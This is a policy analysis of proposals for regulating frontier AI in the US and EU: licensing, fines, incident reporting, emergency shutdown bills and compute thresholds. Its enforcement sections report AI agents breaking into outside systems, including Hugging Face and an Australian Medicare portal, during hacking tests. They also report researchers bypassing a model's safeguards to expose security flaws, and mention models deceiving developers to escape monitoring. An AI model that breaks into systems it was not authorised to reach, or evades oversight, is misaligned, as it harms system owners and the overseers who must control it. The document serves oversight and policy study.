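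Reports differ on how long before release companies would submit their models. Kahn writes that it would be at least 30 days, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives "up to 30 days", which would allow a company to submit a model the day before release.

The proposal attracted unusually wide support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes licensing, preferred the proposal to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio accepted the voluntary start for pragmatic reasons but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Amodei went further and wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, which is why Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

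The US government had already chosen a voluntary process in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order lets developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and rules out mandatory licensing, according to The Standard. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers already face something like a licensing system, but without published standards or a clear route of appeal.

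ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Its examiners would inspect companies and test their models, including those used only internally. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. Requiring adequate frameworks would fix a weakness in the state laws, under which a developer can comply by following an undemanding plan.

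ARI would introduce private verifiers in phases. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Later, each developer would also choose a government-accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the final phase, the government would assign a second verifier in place of its own full examination, but would still conduct a share of examinations itself. Two reviewers can catch more dangerous models than one. If each performed like the review in the worked example, made mistakes independently and could refuse a model on its own, only about 0.5% of approved models would be dangerous. But they would also refuse 19% of safe models, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. The gain in safety would be smaller if both used the same tests and missed the same dangers.

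ARI would require a developer's framework to include conditions for stopping, and would let senior officials order a halt to a dangerous activity in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI does not propose a general licence for every release.

The EU AI Office also works without licences. Developers report to it but do not need its approval before release.

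| Institution | Power over a release | Who pays | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar department | Must approve it | Congress, presumably | Development plans, then inspection before release |
| Hassabis's standards body | None at first; its tests could later become compulsory | The leading AI companies | Voluntary at first, about 30 days before release |
| Review under the June 2026 order | No licence | The federal government | Voluntary, before release |
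| EU AI Office | No prior approval, but it can act against a model | The EU budget | Developers' reports, and legal powers to demand more |
| ARI's design | Binding standards and temporary emergency orders | The government; developers' fees pay private verifiers through a central fund | Continuous, including models used internally |

### Independence, secrecy and trust

FINRA's record suggests how industry funding might affect an AI regulator. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy, SLCG, identified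 at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it has its own interest in finding fault, but the discrepancy still needs explaining.

FINRA's board already has more public members than industry representatives. In their analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The researchers propose instead that only funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest organisations carry out the evaluations. ARI's central fund would similarly prevent a developer from paying its verifiers directly, and ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer.

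Unlike FINRA, a body that tests AI models would have to handle national security secrets, such as the discovery that a model can design a new weapon. With early access to every leading model, it would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such a body could become an extension of the intelligence agencies, or that it could avoid sensitive subjects and leave the United States to learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. They suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving developers confidential findings, and classifying only the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories in place before the first secret finding because officials tend to classify more when the limits are vague.

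An American body might also struggle to get others to accept its judgements. Allied governments may be reluctant to treat an organisation funded by American companies as an international authority. Americans who worry about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that tests only for dangers that companies and security agencies care about. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. This would probably increase trust, but it would also give the board more to disagree about in the month it has to review a model.

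Access is easier to secure, at least in principle. Developers now usually grant it one release at a time, but Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want evaluation to become a profession with scholarships and stable careers, because the necessary expertise is increasingly concentrated in the companies. Their last concern is measurement, because even a fully independent regulator would have to rely on tests with the weaknesses described earlier.

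### Staff, money and the new federal task force

Existing institutions are small for the work licensing would involve. By 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 employees, but many worked on matters such as research funding and the rest of the AI Act, which left far fewer who could examine a frontier model. Its initial budget was about €46.5 million. The UK's AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. That was a large budget for a government testing body, but less than the $100 million a company would have to spend on training in a year before ARI's rules covered it.

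The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had much less funding. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A licensing agency with that record would struggle to keep reviewers long enough for them to learn the job.

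In October 2026 the federal government created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force rather than a licensing agency. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, heads the force. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defence official among its other members. The force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role.

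Clayton had already rejected a pause on more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that consumer protection, product liability and other existing laws can deal with harms from AI. He wants to promote AI and safety together, as he says the United States did with aviation. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people had raised doubts about whether the agency could promote the industry while regulating it.

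Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a standards body under the SEC, much like the one Hassabis proposed. Clayton's background might make that model attractive to him. But putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge makes Nguyen and colleagues' concern about secrecy more pressing.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator short of staff can let the companies it regulates do some of the checking. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than FAA officials could, and the FAA would need far more staff to replace them. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

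The new aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier versions, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing revised its MCAS software so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design and could operate at low speeds. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about these changes. According to the final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic.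 Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA also had a chance to act after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, several months later, and after most other countries had done so. A power to withdraw approval therefore does little if officials are reluctant to use it against a product already in service.

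Congress tightened the system in 2020, for example by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. It kept delegation, probably sensibly, since the FAA still could not do all the work itself. An AI regulator would be further behind the companies in expertise and have less history to guide it. ARI's proposal that the government keep doing some examinations itself in every area of risk would help, because officials who regularly do the work are more likely to notice when a company has left something out. They could still miss a late change like the one to MCAS unless the developer had to report it.

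### Arguments against licensing

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each rule matters far more to a few companies than to any one member of the public, so the companies work harder to influence it. Frontier AI seems especially vulnerable to this problem, known as regulatory capture, because only a handful of developers would need licences and the regulator would depend on them for access, information and perhaps recruits.

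Supporters of licensing can point to safeguards against regulatory capture. ARI would rotate examiners, restrict moves between regulators and developers, and investigate when two examinations of the same developer reach very different results. These rules should reduce the risk of capture but cannot remove it. A captured regulator could be worse than none, because its approval would reassure the public and might help a careless developer defend itself in court. To limit that legal advantage, ARI would give developers no legal immunity for passing an examination.

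Licensing can also protect large companies without anyone bribing or befriending an official. If an application costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. A newcomer also has no safety record to show. Suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies ask for regulation that their smaller competitors would find harder to bear. Most proposals address this by exempting smaller developers, and a company that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford the application. This is less reassuring for a successful newcomer that has just reached the licensing threshold, has investors waiting and has no experience of the process.

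Each month of review also delays the benefits of a better model, which might help a scientist find a treatment sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American drug rules, adopted after the thalidomide disaster, had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. AI has one advantage over medicines here, because customers can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement. The losses from a pause of unknown length, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would be much greater than those from a 30-day review.

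The Trump administration is more concerned about the strategic harm of delay. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports Trump's argument that a slowdown could help Chinese firms, and Clayton's view that the United States could deal with AI's risks better if it were first. This is a serious argument against one country imposing a long delay on its own, but a weaker one against a review that catches a model with poor safeguards, since such a model could also harm the country that built it.

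Finally, a legislature might write rules before anyone understands the risks, and officials might be slow to admit the mistake. ARI would revise its standards regularly and let the law expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But it would also require that the level of safety never fall from one set of standards to the next. That prevents developers from lobbying for weaker rules, but it assumes that the regulator can tell whether replacing an obsolete test would reduce safety. If officials are already stopping releases at their discretion, waiting for better knowledge before writing rules means developers have to satisfy criteria they cannot read.

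### Banning superintelligence

Some people think licensing is the wrong approach for the most powerful systems, however well the regulator works. Regulators improve licensing by correcting mistakes, as the FAA did after the 737 MAX crashes. If a system far more capable than people escaped human control, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

Russell suggested that people might tolerate a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI. Suppose that 10% of the systems submitted for review would certainly cause extinction if approved, and that the review wrongly refused 10% of the safe ones. To keep the chance that an approved system was fatal below Russell's figure, the review could approve no more than about one in 12 million of the fatal systems. No test of an AI system comes close to that accuracy. The 10% share of fatal systems is only an assumption, and a lower share would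 make the task easier.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Several employees of leading AI companies support it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not take the gamble.

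Defining the banned system is difficult. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Someone would still have to choose the tasks, decide which humans to compare with, and recognise the second kind of system before it acted.

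To stop developers before they reach that point, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists among these the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's own functions. Current models can already write convincing lies, so under a strict reading of the first item, the bill could ban much of what the industry sells. A looser reading would need tests and thresholds, which a licensing agency also uses. A ban would therefore need a capable regulator to identify systems approaching the threshold, and the bill provides for one.

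Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. One possibility is a ban that ends when set conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Russell's barrier would have much the same effect for as long as nobody could demonstrate safety. A developer who did demonstrate it could proceed, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill the developer would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

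## Enforcement, incident reports and emergency orders

A ban, a licence condition or a promise in a safety framework restrains a developer only if breaking it costs more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violation, *F* the fine, and *G* the company's gain from the violation. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

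*p* × *F* > *G*

If a violation is worth $5 million and the authorities catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

### What the fines amount to

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Mondaq, the EU maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two bills before the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would fine developers for each day a violation lasts.

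Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue run rate was over $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute. The last column of the table shows how long the company would take to bring in the amount of each fine at that rate.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million for a repeat violation | 34 minutes |
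| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover (about $1.4 billion at the run rate) or €15 million | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | 11 minutes; just under 2 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million per day; $20 million per day for defying an emergency order | 22 minutes; just under 4 hours |

A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, but the EU fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far lower for a company growing this fast. If Anthropic's turnover in that year had been a tenth of its run rate, the maximum EU fine would be $141 million instead of $1.4 billion, which is still 141 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

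Suppose a developer skips a required risk assessment to release a model a week early, which raises that week's revenue by 5%. At Anthropic's run rate, the gain would be about $45 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. A $1.4 billion fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above about 3%. A California prosecutor might count several violations in one episode, but would need more than 45, at $1 million each, to outweigh the gain.

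Companies don't usually decide to let a model break into someone else's computers, so a fine for unauthorised entry would work mainly by giving them a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose that better isolation of a test network costs $5 million and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%, and that investigators trace half of all break-ins to the developer responsible. The precaution then lowers the expected number of fines by 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.04. A $1 million fine would therefore justify spending only $40,000 on it, and the fine would have to exceed $125 million to justify the full $5 million.

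A developer that breaks the rules may also face bad publicity and lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when their AI agents hack other people's systems. Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe, a three-month ban on sales there would cost it about $2.4 billion at its May revenue run rate. A company cannot treat prison as a business expense, and the FRONTIER Act would allow sentences of up to ten years for people who wilfully violate an emergency order.

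### How violations come to light

Punishment depends first on someone discovering the violation. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's servers, so the laws rely heavily on developers to report their own failures.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

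These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer with poor monitoring may never miss a deadline because it doesn't learn of its incidents. An enforcement agency that only checks whether reports arrive on time would overlook such a company, and might think it safer than a rival that reports every problem it finds.

A developer also has a reason to conceal an incident it has noticed. Suppose reporting it would cost $10 million in investigations and lost customers, and there is a 20% chance that it would come out anyway. Concealment then has a lower expected cost unless discovery would cost the company more than $50 million. American aviation regulators encourage reporting by waiving certain penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act would combine fines with possible leniency.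 When setting a fine, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily and made good-faith efforts to comply.

Whistleblowers matter most when there is no outside victim to complain, such as when a developer skips a test it promised to run. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers. A software engineer who happens to see something worrying may fall outside that group. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses may notice when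 a model's documentation is wrong, but they depend on the developer and may hesitate to accuse it.

Finally, a regulator can request information, which can uncover documents that nobody volunteered. But officials need to know roughly what to ask for, and they have to judge the answers with the limited staff described earlier.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI identified its models as involved on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent used one of OpenAI's GPT models and another, unreleased model, and that the breach happened during an internal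 test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was adding stronger protections to its training and testing.

The first public warning therefore came from the victim, Hugging Face, five days before the developer linked its own models to the attack. Victims are useful for detecting incidents because they have no reason to protect the developer. But Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who can recognise an unusual intrusion. A small charity or a local clinic might not notice one, and even a victim who does may be unable to tell whose model was responsible.

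Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials could already ask for more information, and the companies had good reason to cooperate because they knew the Commission would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August.

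In the second OpenAI case, the company learned in August that its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reported this on 10 September. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. It may have met a 15-day deadline, but it would have missed a 72-hour one. The shorter deadline matters to the owner of a compromised system, who may need to close the intruder's route in and find out what it reached.

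California's rules probably did not require a report in either case. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in that physically hurts nobody doesn't meet that condition. Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the deception part excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. This helps explain why Newsom used an executive order in September to ask for advice on widening the definition.

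Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so an outsider who suspects a violation can complain but cannot sue the developer under the act. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disagreed, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows why process standards can be hard to enforce. The developer writes the text that a court would have to interpret, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

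### How far Europe has gone

The EU AI Act lets the Commission respond in stages, through its AI Office. It starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the model and help from independent experts. It can then require the developer to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Commission can impose fines under Article 101 without reaching the later stages, because refusing an information request is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

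The AI Office sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the regulator, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients of the first set.

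By October the inquiries were clearly about the break-ins. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. The AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

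Four months after its powers began, the AI Office was still gathering information. This pace may be reasonable, because a regulator that restricts a model on weak evidence may lose in court, and the first case will set expectations for later ones. But leading developers may release several new models in four months, so an investigation can easily end after the model it concerns has left the market.

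In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every stage of the enforcement process, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about evaluation results. The AI Office's questions have the same weakness as self-reporting, because the company under investigation supplies the answers. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer helps only if someone can detect it.

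The AI Act may not cover these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest its reach. One difficulty is that the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that an internal test of an unreleased model is exempt. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, that the agents reached a real company's computers, and that one of the models involved was already on sale. The dispute could take years to settle.

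### The June restriction

A government that expects harm within days needs a faster power. The US government used one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

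The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic applied the brief suspension described earlier to all customers because it could not check their nationality in real time.

The episode showed that the government could get a frontier model taken offline quickly without a new law, but also that using a power designed for another purpose has drawbacks. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but the reported problem was a fault in the model's safeguards, which American criminals could have exploited as easily as foreign ones. An order aimed at the fault could have required Anthropic to disable the affected capability and specified what it had to fix before restoring it.

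### Two bills for emergency orders

Two bipartisan bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary stop an AI model in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Some accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, date the FRONTIER Act to June, probably because Obernolte and Trahan released a much longer discussion draft on 4 June, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms the July date.

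| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a "covered incident" has occurred | When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no harm has occurred |
| What it can stop | Running the model and giving people access to it | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
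| First appeal | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the application |

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that cost over $100 million in computation to train. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, it would require them to be able to shut their systems down. This duty is more basic than those that follow an order, because an order achieves little if the company doesn't know how to carry it out. After an order, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review.

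The FRONTIER Act has no such verification step, but its rules on the order itself are more carefully written. Each order must identify the danger, describe what it restricts and state the conditions for lifting it. An order would by default also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a small change and renaming the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted, a company could remain subject to an order indefinitely, and its petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

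A wrongful order covering all of Anthropic's models for 45 days would cost the company about $5.8 billion in revenue at its May run rate. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the first order on a preliminary judgement, and courts could not block it before a final order except on constitutional grounds. That is hard on a developer that has done nothing wrong, though the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. ARI's 72-hour limit on orders without a court's approval would give the developer more protection. Neither approach is clearly better, because a judge with no technical staff might find it hard to assess a danger in three days, but an official who faces no court for weeks has less reason to be careful.

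The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under the act itself or another law that expressly refers to it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so if both passed as introduced, some shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security might be invalid. This restriction would also prevent the Commerce Department from citing such a risk to repeat its June action, though officials could still claim that export controls served another purpose.

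### What a shutdown can stop

A shutdown order can stop a company from running a model on its own servers. Agents that depend on those servers would stop working, and customers would lose access. If the model is about to do something harmful, or is in the middle of a long attack, the order could prevent most of the damage.

The order cannot retrieve data that an agent has already copied to another computer, remove programs it has left running there, or make a stolen password secret again. It also doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department is to consider moving organisations that rely on a model to backup systems or earlier versions, to limit disruption. The actions listed in the Act do not include stopping training, so a developer might be free to continue training a more capable successor.

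A regulator also has to know whom to order. Nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face until somebody knew the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI made that connection on 21 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. An order that day would have been too late to stop the first attack, though it could have prevented a second by the same agents.

### Why the Hugging Face breach might not count

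The AI Kill Switch Act limits covered incidents to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the Hugging Face breach might not have allowed the government to order a shutdown, because the agents that broke in were taking part in an internal test. Another obstacle, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and one of the models had not been released.

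Both obstacles are open to argument. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and a lawyer could say that an environment is no longer controlled once the model has left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which leaves OpenAI with a good defence. OpenAI might also count as a covered company even if this particular model was unreleased, because it sells other expensive models. The department could resolve some of this by rule, since the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill doesn't let it change the definition of an incident, though, and that definition contains the exclusion of tests.

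The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill, but the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. They probably wrote the exclusion with ordinary tests in mind, and it is sensible for those. Evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour, sometimes thousands of times, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the regulator and discourage testing. A narrower exclusion could cover only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. A simulated attack on a simulated bank would be exempt, but any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer would have to be reported, whether the model was on sale or still in the laboratory.

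The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this for reporting. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and makes no exception for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads this as covering any model that escapes from its test environment. A developer might dispute that reading, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". But under the term's natural meaning, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its models were responsible.

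The threshold for an emergency order is much higher. The bill uses SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk almost unchanged (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) and requires the risk to be present or impending. To stop OpenAI's tests after the breach, the Secretary would have had to argue that the agents might soon do something far worse. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower damage threshold of ten deaths or $100 million. It requires no damage for a loss of control, but then excludes tests. Sponsors of both bills used the incident to argue for legislation, but under either bill as introduced, the government would have had a weak case for intervening in it.

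### The dispute over state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. "New" could be read as exempting laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

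Supporters want developers to answer to one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, including many unrelated to frontier safety. The three frontier laws are very similar, so the cost of complying with all of them is probably modest.

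The bill would be stricter than California's law in some ways. Its fines would accumulate daily, its reporting deadline would be shorter, and state attorneys general could receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. But the clause limiting state law has no delay of its own, while the federal government would have up to 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. Developers might therefore have no enforceable duty to report incidents for up to six months after the bill became law.

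A federal law can also act as a floor, which overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. Trahan proposed this change on 19 November, in a summary of a revised bill whose full text she had not released by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that acts as a ceiling, and is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. A floor would let California respond to the next incident without waiting for Congress, but somebody would have to decide which law is stricter if, for instance, a state demanded faster reports but imposed smaller fines. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide, and it would probably be the courts.

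Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the final weeks of its term, though the bill was still in committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold both chambers, by 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). To enact a bill, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

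## Who the rules reach: thresholds, open models and other countries

A single national standard would settle which government makes the rules for American developers, but it would still have to define which models and companies it covers. Developers outside that definition would not need a safety framework, audits or incident reports. Lawmakers have mostly based coverage on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

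### Counting the operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication). California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A language model learns from text divided into tokens. For each token, the computer carries out about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The estimate is therefore:

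training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's rules on systemic risk would cover such a model but California's law would not.

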